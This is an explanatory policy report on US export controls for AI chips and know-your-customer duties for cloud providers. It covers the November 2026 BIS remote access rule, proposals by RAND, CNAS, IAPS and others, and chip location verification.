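# Cloud know-your-customer rules and chip export controls as ways to limit adversary compute

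## How the two controls work and what US law requires

The United States tries to limit China's and other adversaries' access to compute, the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most compute comes from specialised chips designed by US companies such as Nvidia. A chip export control requires a government licence to ship specified chips to certain places, buyers or uses. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a cloud provider to establish, before and during service, who its customer is and who owns or stands behind that customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls, and a BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 combines the two controls.

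If a Chinese AI firm wants to use 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip under US export control since 2022, it could try to buy them. The seller would need a BIS licence whether the chips were going to Shanghai or to the firm's subsidiary in Singapore, because BIS looks at where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered as well as at the delivery address.

The firm can also smuggle chips. For example, a reseller in Malaysia could buy them legally and send them on to China. Moving a legally exported chip to a buyer or country for which no licence was given is called diversion, and smuggling is deliberate diversion. The export control forbids this, but by then nobody the US government deals with has the chips. One proposed remedy is location verification, meaning technical checks on roughly where a chip is after sale. A KYC rule doesn't prevent smuggling because no cloud provider is involved.

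The firm can also rent H100s from a data centre in Japan or Virginia, which keeps the chips in its own racks and sells the firm time on them over a network. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and using a chip without possessing it is called remote access. Nobody ships the firm anything, so a control on shipping has little effect. KYC rules instead require providers to check who their customers are, because only the provider deals with the firm directly. The Commerce Department proposed such a requirement for US cloud providers in 2024.

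### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing fell outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. It reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains BIS's reasoning for hosted software. An export takes place when hardware leaves the country, or when someone abroad obtains software or code. A foreign customer who runs a program on a US server has obtained neither, as long as the customer cannot download the program and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology.

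That reading was reasonable in 2009, but for AI chips it meant that the Chinese firm could be blocked from owning 1,000 H100s yet face no obstacle to using the same chips remotely. The position still stood at the start of 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) described BIS as not treating cloud services as exports.

Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, distinguish the gap involving data centres in third countries from the gap involving those inside the United States. Chips in a third-country data centre had to be exported there, and BIS has authority to attach conditions to that export, including conditions on who may later use the chips. When the data centre is inside the United States, there is no export for BIS to attach conditions to. BIS could therefore close much of the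 third-country gap by itself, but closing the domestic gap requires either new legislation or some legal authority other than export control.

### The chip rules from 2022 to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them. The headquarters test that blocks the firm's Singapore subsidiary dates from this period. In its regulatory text, BIS gives the example of a "PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" located in another country. A Chinese cloud company therefore could not get round the rules by building abroad with its own chips, but the rules did not affect a Chinese company that rented from a Japanese or Malaysian owner.

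These rules reach well beyond the United States because of BIS's foreign direct product rule. It puts a chip made in Taiwan under US jurisdiction if its manufacture depends on US technology, even when one non-US company sells it to another.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to deal with all overseas data centres at once. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The rule capped most countries outside a small circle of allies at 790 million total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules. TPP is operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs roughly 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives about 15,800 TPP, so the cap came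 to about 50,000 H100s per country. Analysts often express mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute.

BIS was prepared to raise a country's cap by up to 100% if its government committed to protecting the chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Data-centre operators could also apply for their own approval as "validated end users", which came with security obligations and limits on cloud access. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the start of general compliance.

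Compliance never started because the Trump administration announced that same month, after protests from industry and US partners and allies, that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took eighteen months, during which companies could not be sure which parts of the old structure still applied to them.

Policy on direct sales to China loosened during the wait. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, moved export applications for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This class covers chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 is below both limits, so the firm in the example gained a real but uncertain chance of buying lawfully.

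The opening was narrow because the Federal Register text kept the presumption of denial for chips reexported to China from a third country and applied it to Chinese-owned users outside China. BIS also made licences conditional on checks of remote customers, a method it used again in November.

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the headquarters test still applied. Its status had been unclear because the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which was not being enforced, had rewritten the paragraph containing the test. The test predated that rule, so overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences everywhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to keep applying for them. Under the bureau's guidance, bona fide data-centre operators whose activities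 were otherwise consistent with the EAR did not have to stop them, so rental continued.

### The remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the replacement in mid-November 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and takes public comments afterwards. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule. It says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipment.

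The core is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre supplying significant compute to a company whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that the January rule applied to chips for Chinese-owned users abroad. On paper, the firm therefore has a better chance of getting compute in Japan by renting it than by owning the chips.

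The EAR defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. An exporter who ships 5,000 chips to a new data centre without ever asking who the tenants are cannot count on ignorance as a defence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. The conversion is simple:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per H100 ≈ 760 H100s

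The firm's 1,000 H100s total 15.8 million TPP, so a single data centre abroad that rents it all of them exceeds the threshold. Two data centres that each rent it 500 (7.9 million TPP) are both below the threshold, provided they count as separate. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That definition covers one operator who splits a cluster across two connected buildings. It seems much less likely to cover unrelated companies that share a customer, so the obvious way round the rule is to rent from several of them. Training one large model across sites without fast links between them is slow and awkward, but running finished models for users is easy to split.

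It is less clear whether the compute of several Chinese customers at one data centre counts separately or together. In the preamble, BIS refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If ten Chinese customers had 100 H100s each, the data centre would be over the threshold under the second wording but far below it under the first. Morrison Foerster says industry should comment on the threshold and the method of aggregation in particular. The comment period runs to 19 January 2027.

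This chip control affects cloud services because it also covers chips that are already in place. Under the EAR, a "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in what an item is used for, even if the item stays where it is. Suppose a Japanese data centre bought its H100s for Japanese customers and two years later signs the Chinese firm as a tenant. The new contract is a transfer, so the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence for it. This requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, including a company that had no part in the original export. It still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for products with only a small share of US content does not apply.

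The operator therefore has to know its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explicitly requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" that extends to direct and indirect ownership or control. Although the rule licenses chips, it works as a know-your-customer duty for foreign data centres, enforced through their supply of hardware. BIS did not have to declare that renting is an export, and the 2009 opinion still stands in a reduced form.

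Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS's power over a foreign operator therefore depends on how much the operator needs future exports, and is greater over one that expects to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips than over one that already has all the chips it wants. BIS has also taken positions in the rule on whether some past rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. Morrison Foerster call these assertions "significant but contestable", and the 2009 and 2014 opinions give operators a reason to contest them.

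BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers and videos for social media users, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese internet companies run such systems on a very large scale, so the exemption could cover a lot of chips. It also makes the operator's job harder because it depends on what the customer does with the chips, whereas ownership can be checked in company records. A customer can use the same chips to rank videos and, at other times, to train a language model.

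A separate part of the rule controls exports by destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal, unless the buyer has a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reported that this exclusion depends on monthly reports. A US cloud company can fill a data centre in Malaysia without a destination licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exclusion covers only the five-country requirement, so § 744.24 still applies if the US company rents more than 12 million TPP of that capacity to Chinese customers.

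BIS has threatened governments as well as companies. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its national caps, and tightens the checks that chip factories make on designers in restricted countries.

### Compute inside the United States

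The rule requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within a single *foreign* country. A Virginia operator that installs chips in Virginia and rents them to a Chinese firm does none of these things, so it does not need a licence under the rule. In its summary, BIS also described the restrictions as applying to shipments to "overseas data centers".

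The rule almost certainly does not cover compute inside the United States. BIS does refer in the preamble to data centres "wherever located", but read together with the triggers, this most likely means any foreign country, including allies, and not only places with a smuggling problem. A firm that the rule shuts out of Japan can therefore still seek compute in Virginia.

The November rule also removed an indirect check on domestic training when it rescinded the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS had added a warning sign, or "red flag", for US cloud providers. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), it concerned a provider in the United States that trains an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then hands over the weights.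 Although the training took place in the United States, BIS could regulate the export of the resulting weights.

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would supply the missing authority. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, so that BIS could license remote access itself and penalise violations. The bill concerns a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location than the hardware, according to eeNews Europe (2026). That description fits a server in Virginia as well as one in Japan. Baker McKenzie notes in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that the power depends on a determination that use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill would only authorise controls, and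 BIS would still have to write them. Latham & Watkins told cloud providers in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) to start preparing in case it does.

The Senate has its own version, S. 3519. Its sponsor, Dave McCormick, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for chips under US jurisdiction (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). That is right for rentals inside the United States, but the November rule showed that it was too pessimistic for data centres abroad. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has proposed widening the Senate text.

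Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) presents it as an answer to adversaries who rent from American cloud providers what they may not buy. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse, which is a much weaker mechanism than the press release suggests. Providers worried about breaching a customer's confidence might welcome the legal cover, but the bill would not require any provider to look for misuse.

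In late June 2026, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) still had the Remote Access Security Act on its list of bills to support. BIS wrote the November rule entirely in terms of exports, reexports and transfers, which suggests that Congress had not given it broader authority by then. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills not enacted by then will have to be reintroduced.

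## The case for controlling access through cloud providers

In July 2023 a bill in Congress proposed to stop companies from supporting remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, opposed a blanket ban and proposed a narrower approach. They expected that under a ban US cloud companies would lose business while Chinese developers found compute elsewhere. Nobody was formally tracking how much compute Chinese companies rented, and Egan and Heim wanted the government to find that out before deciding whom to cut off.

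Egan and Heim's scheme borrows from banking, where the law requires banks to identify their customers to help catch money laundering. A compute provider would run full checks only on customers approaching a threshold, defined as a total number of calculations, so a customer could reach it with many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which would have covered only a handful of developers.

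Above the threshold, the provider would collect a company's incorporation papers and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it). The provider would check these against government registries, ask what the compute was for and monitor for use that didn't match the answer. It would report customers that fit a government description of high risk, such as a company with no clear source of funding. It would also refuse unlicensed companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. A Chinese AI company that wasn't on the list would have to identify itself but could then keep renting. This is much milder than the November 2026 rule, which depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters.

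The banking precedent is only partly encouraging. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing them, and reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Egan and Heim therefore wanted a dedicated unit in the Commerce Department and penalties large enough to matter to a big cloud company.

### What a provider can see

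*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from identity checks to four roles for cloud providers. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models from theft. As a record keeper, it retains data on how much compute each customer used. As a verifier, it checks that customers are who they claim to be and are doing roughly what they declared. As an enforcer, it limits or ends their access. The paper rated record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible because providers already do both. It was less confident about security, which it judged adequate against opportunistic attackers but not against persistent experts.

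Verification is harder because cloud companies promise not to read their customers' work. They can still learn a good deal from the bill. Providers charge by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour, and chip-hours convert into calculations. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment they sent to BIS, did this for 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. They assumed that a large training run gets about 40% of a chip's maximum speed. For an H100 the arithmetic is:

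989 × 10^12 operations per second × 40% × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

10^26 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

At the $5 per chip-hour they assumed, this comes to about $350 million, enough to run about 48,000 H100s for 60 days. A provider would notice an order of that size. Heim and Egan noted that even a request for more than 512 chips usually meant negotiating with the provider. For customers whose use grows gradually, they proposed warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, with access ending at 100% if the customer hadn't passed the checks.

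A threshold of 10^26 operations covers developers of the largest models, but it misses a company that trains smaller ones, or that rents compute for routine work to free its own chips for training. The firm in the earlier example, with 1,000 H100s, uses about 8.8 million chip-hours a year and would take eight years to reach 10^26 operations. The November rule's threshold of about 760 H100s covers it from the first day. Heim and Egan saw this problem and suggested that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much compute US providers were renting to each region.

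A total also doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model or ran finished models for millions of users. The type of cluster and its network traffic can help distinguish the two. Large training runs need thousands of chips with fast links between them, and most of their traffic stays inside the cluster. A public service sends a steady stream of short responses to many internet addresses and tends to slow down at night. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably tell the two apart, but they listed as unsolved the problem of customers deliberately disguising their workloads.

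They did not think a provider could check what data a model was trained on without seeing the customer's code or data. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which uses hardware to prevent even the provider from seeing either. Providers can therefore enforce limits on who rents computing power, and on how much they rent, far more reliably than rules that depend on the customer's purpose, such as the November rule's exemption for recommender systems.

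### Renting instead of selling

Heim and Egan's comment to BIS also compared the control a government keeps over chips after a sale with the control available when a provider rents them out.

| Control over | Chips sold abroad | Compute rented out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Covers the first destination but not resale | Provider can refuse by location or jurisdiction, if it checks users well enough |
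| End user | Covers the first buyer only | Provider can keep verifying customers and cut off those that fail |
| Quantity | No view of use after the sale | Provider sees how much compute each customer uses |
| Duration | No way to change the terms after export | Provider can restrict or end access at any time |

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of renting, because it sets what a diligent provider could do (right-hand column) against what chip controls achieved in 2023 (left-hand column). Heim and Egan noted that a government can punish illegal resale when it detects it, and that mechanisms built into chips might one day allow some control after sale. The row on duration is the hardest to dispute, because a seller in 2023 could not switch off a chip in Shanghai.

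RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) turned the comparison into a policy proposal. RAND, a research organisation, published the commentary in August, after President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from selling China the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, republished it. CNAS's *Sharper* (2025) credits this commentary and two others jointly to Geoffrey Gertz, Janet Egan, Liza Tobin, Lennart Heim and Matt Pottinger.

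Supporters of the H20 sales argued that the exports earned money and kept China dependent on US technology. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, called that dependence fleeting because the Chinese developer DeepSeek was already adapting its models to run on Chinese chips. The RAND commentary countered that renting out the chips would bring similar benefits while keeping the hardware under American control.

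The main premise of the case for cloud controls is that the United States can shut off access if relations worsen or a threat appears. Suppose a Chinese company gets 10,000 chips that each last four years, or 40,000 chip-years of compute. If it rents them and the US government cuts it off after one year, it has used 10,000 chip-years and loses the other 30,000. The provider still has the chips and can rent them to someone else. If the company had bought the chips, it would still have them after a cutoff and could use the remaining 30,000 chip-years.

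This is a large advantage over selling the chips, but not over refusing to supply them at all, which would have denied all 40,000 chip-years if it held. The first year may also matter more than the other three. If the chips are H100s, 10,000 of them supply about 88 million chip-hours in a year, more than the 70 million needed for a training run of 10^26 operations. The customer can download the finished model and keep it after the cut-off. A customer that expects to lose access could also rent 40,000 chips for one year, if a provider has that many free, and get all 40,000 chip-years before anyone reacts. A buyer would have to pay for four times as many chips to get that much compute in one year.

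RAND's commentary also argues that providers could monitor their customers. Know-your-customer checks would let providers look for links to the Chinese military, and renters would find it harder than owners to pass compute on to others. That seems right, but it depends on providers having a duty to check, and US law imposed no such duty on cloud providers in general when the commentary appeared. Monitoring also takes continuing work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access as a move from blocking individual shipments to managing the use of compute over time, which depends more on day-to-day compliance.

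The premise about leverage is weaker. According to the RAND commentary, every renewal of a rental contract is a chance to negotiate, whereas a buyer replaces its chips only every three to four years. But *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, so renewals there come up less often than chip replacements. The US government could still order a cut-off mid-contract where it has the authority, but the provider would lose years of expected income and so has a strong reason to lobby against it.

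Renting should also earn US companies more when the cloud provider is American, such as Amazon or Microsoft, because Nvidia gets paid for the chip and the provider then charges for its use. When the Chinese technology company Tencent rents from a Japanese provider, as Tan reports it has, the rental income goes to Japan, and the US government can pressure the provider mainly through its need for more chips. The whole case for renting is strongest for American providers with data centres in the United States. But the November rule almost certainly leaves out those rentals, so a Chinese company can get the access without the controls that are supposed to justify it.

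Tan adds a possible benefit for intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer that trains its models on an American cloud might reveal how advanced those models are. Tan leaves open how valuable this is and thinks Chinese companies most likely prefer data centres in third countries because US agencies can see less there. If so, the developers of most interest are the least likely to be watched. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the assurance KYC supporters give every other foreign customer that providers won't look inside their work.

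### The 2024 proposed rule and the response

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks and AI reporting for US cloud providers without waiting for Congress. Its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), relied on presidential emergency powers over foreign transactions and combined two executive orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI added reporting on model training.

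US cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services would each have needed a customer identification programme to verify foreign customers and their beneficial owners. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the Secretary of Commerce could also have prohibited or set conditions on customers from particular foreign jurisdictions. That would have given the government a way to stop Chinese customers from using data centres in Virginia, which the export rules still lack.

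Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might help someone carry out cyberattacks or other malicious online activity. According to Lu (2025) in *Compute Monitoring*, a report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses. But the proposal didn't settle how to determine a model's capabilities. Providers can count the chip-hours a customer uses, but they can't tell from that whether a half-trained model will be good at hacking. They would still have had to assess the model's capabilities themselves, according to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*.

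In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade group i2Coalition wanted to let providers rely on what customers certify about their own models. That would be cheap and would protect privacy, but a customer with something to hide would sign a false certification. A trigger based on compute alone, which Heim and Egan had supported, avoids the guesswork but means reporting some harmless models. Lu's legal analysis also favours this trigger, because Lu thinks the US Constitution probably allows mandatory reports on the amount of compute used, but that making providers open encrypted customer data may be an unconstitutional search.

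Other objections concerned how many people the rule would affect. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* describes a definition of cloud infrastructure wide enough to include proxy services and the systems that look up website names. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a digital-rights group, stressed that providers would have to collect identifying information from individuals as well as businesses. Providers would presumably have had to collect some of it from Americans too, since they can't know who is foreign without asking. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, objected in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the checks threatened online speech.

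Microsoft called for KYC checks on advanced AI compute in 2023. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reports that the company later asked the Commerce Department to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". These positions are compatible because the two kinds of rule need to cover different customers. A rule against hackers has to cover very small customers, since a hacker may need only one cheap server, while a rule about AI training can exempt nearly all customers.

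The supporters' reply on cost is also convincing mainly for their own scheme. Heim and Egan acknowledged that compliance with financial-crime rules cost $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022, but they expected a KYC scheme for compute to be far cheaper because so few customers would cross a 10^26 threshold. The Commerce Department's proposal had no such threshold for identity checks, so the reply does little to support it. After the proposal came out, Heim and colleagues conceded that some of the measures then under discussion might be too broad.

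Amazon Web Services criticised the proposed rule's effectiveness, telling the Commerce Department that it could drive customers to foreign providers or to less secure equipment of their own (Friedman 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Heim and Egan had raised a similar concern and added that US companies might transfer ownership of their overseas data centres to foreign entities. They thought data-location laws and network delays over long distances would slow any exodus. In the longer term, they wanted allied countries to adopt matching rules, with the US possibly threatening to withhold chips from those that refused.

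Evasion is a problem for any version of KYC. Customers can hide behind shell companies or divide their work among several providers, and Tan lists both among the difficulties facing cloud controls. To counter disguised ownership, Egan and Heim propose requiring information on beneficial owners, which companies should already have for their banks, and having government investigators make spot checks. These measures are more practical for a few dozen very large customers than for millions of small ones.

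Work split across several cloud providers is harder to detect because each provider sees only its own share. Egan and Heim suggested that providers compare customer lists using cryptographic methods that reveal matches without exposing the rest of each list. Competitors that share customer information may violate antitrust law, so Egan and Heim also asked for government guidance or a statutory exemption.

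Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks rested on Trump's 2021 order and could in principle have gone ahead, but Lu still described the rule requiring them as a draft in autumn 2025.

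## The case for controlling the chips, and the case against both

Cloud controls depend on chip controls. If anyone could buy H100s, BIS could not threaten to withhold a foreign data centre's next shipment, and a Chinese firm that failed a cloud provider's checks could buy its own chips and have no provider to question it or cut it off. This is the main argument for treating chip controls as the foundation and customer checks as an addition.

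Customer checks also work only while the provider keeps the chips and obeys the law. The law still requires little customer checking for data centres inside the United States, a gap that CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) criticised in June.

Tan notes that rented compute is enough to train frontier models and analyse intelligence, but that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still require physical possession of the chips. Janet Egan, by then at CNAS, called preventing military use of advanced chips "virtually impossible" in an interview about H200 sales, according to CNAS's *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026).

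Chips are also easier to track than customers, at least at first. Anyone can set up a shell company in days, but only a few factories can make an H100. According to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), Chinese developers used US hardware to train 100 of the 103 models in one count for 2024. A rule that binds a few US chip designers therefore affects almost the whole Chinese industry.

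Chips become harder to track after the first sale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise said a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Most of this happens outside the United States, where US investigators have less reach. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

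### What the think tanks recommend

Analysts who focus on chip controls may also work on cloud rules. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper by Grunewald and Fist for CNAS and IAPS, sets out a plan to prevent smuggling. They think the better performance and larger supply of US chips strongly encourage it. Tim Fist also co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, which describes four roles for cloud providers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want to extend the US lead over China to allow more time for managing AI's risks. They ask US intelligence agencies to work out where China is getting round the chip controls.

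CNAS has published quite different views on renting compute to Chinese companies. The "rent, not sell" commentary that Egan co-wrote treats Chinese customers of American clouds as a source of leverage, while CNAS's June article warns that US cloud infrastructure could be the "missing puzzle piece" for a China short of compute. Both favour checking customers, and the June article calls for a formal system of verification and reporting rather than relying on what providers already know. An ordinary Chinese AI company that passes the checks is a harder case. The commentary generally favours renting to it, while the June article's warning suggests more reluctance.

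Two papers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, also approach chip controls differently. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the controls' first aim as choking off China's access to the future of AI. *Where the Chips Fall* focuses on why that proved difficult. It argues that BIS underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. It also faults BIS for relying too heavily on limits to the speed of connections between chips, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale. These criticisms concern where BIS set the limits, and better drafting can address some of them, but it can't do much about chips that go missing in Malaysia.

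### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is meant to extend chip control past the first sale. The best-supported version relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the server measures how long the reply took.

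Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has gone out and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

10 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a round trip over that distance takes at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. Slow equipment along the route can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. Radio links are faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, but even by radio, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 km away.

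The method needs more care near China. A chip that takes 10 milliseconds to answer a server in Taipei could be in Shanghai, roughly 700 km away. But if a chip answers a server close to the data centre within 1 millisecond, it must be within 100 km of that server, which is less than the width of the Taiwan Strait.

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS researchers judged this approach less precise than satellite positioning (GPS) but harder to fake, and precise enough for export enforcement. They thought it could be implemented fairly cheaply with software alone. They suggested combining it with a central registry of chips, because finding a chip in Vietnam helps only if there is a record that it should be in Malaysia.

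The obvious attack is for a smuggler to extract the key from a chip and put it on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then answer on time while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet, but if 5,000 chips stopped answering at once, BIS would have a good reason to visit the data centre.

Feldgoise and CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the timing method with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. They judged only timing checks and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and Tavenner reports that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. Feldgoise still wanted inspectors to follow up suspicious results, and said nobody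 could know how much smuggling the timing checks would deter.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would have required advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, possibly including regular check-ins with a server. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

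The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. The text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism for detecting diversion. Timing checks would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits, so the Act might not lead to electronic tracking at all. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, sensibly points out that "periodic" audits needn't be unannounced. An operator with a week's warning could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The requirement also applies when chips are exported, reexported or transferred, so it would miss many chips already abroad.

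In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were considering adding three chip-security bills, including the Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Rehman expected the final text in December.

The industry objects partly on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, but never put this in writing. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

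Foster wants the bill to pass, so his testimony isn't neutral, but one of Nvidia's own products makes it more believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. But a smuggler would leave it switched off, and a mandatory check has to work even if the owner objects. The CSET team also judged that inventory software in general falls short on security.

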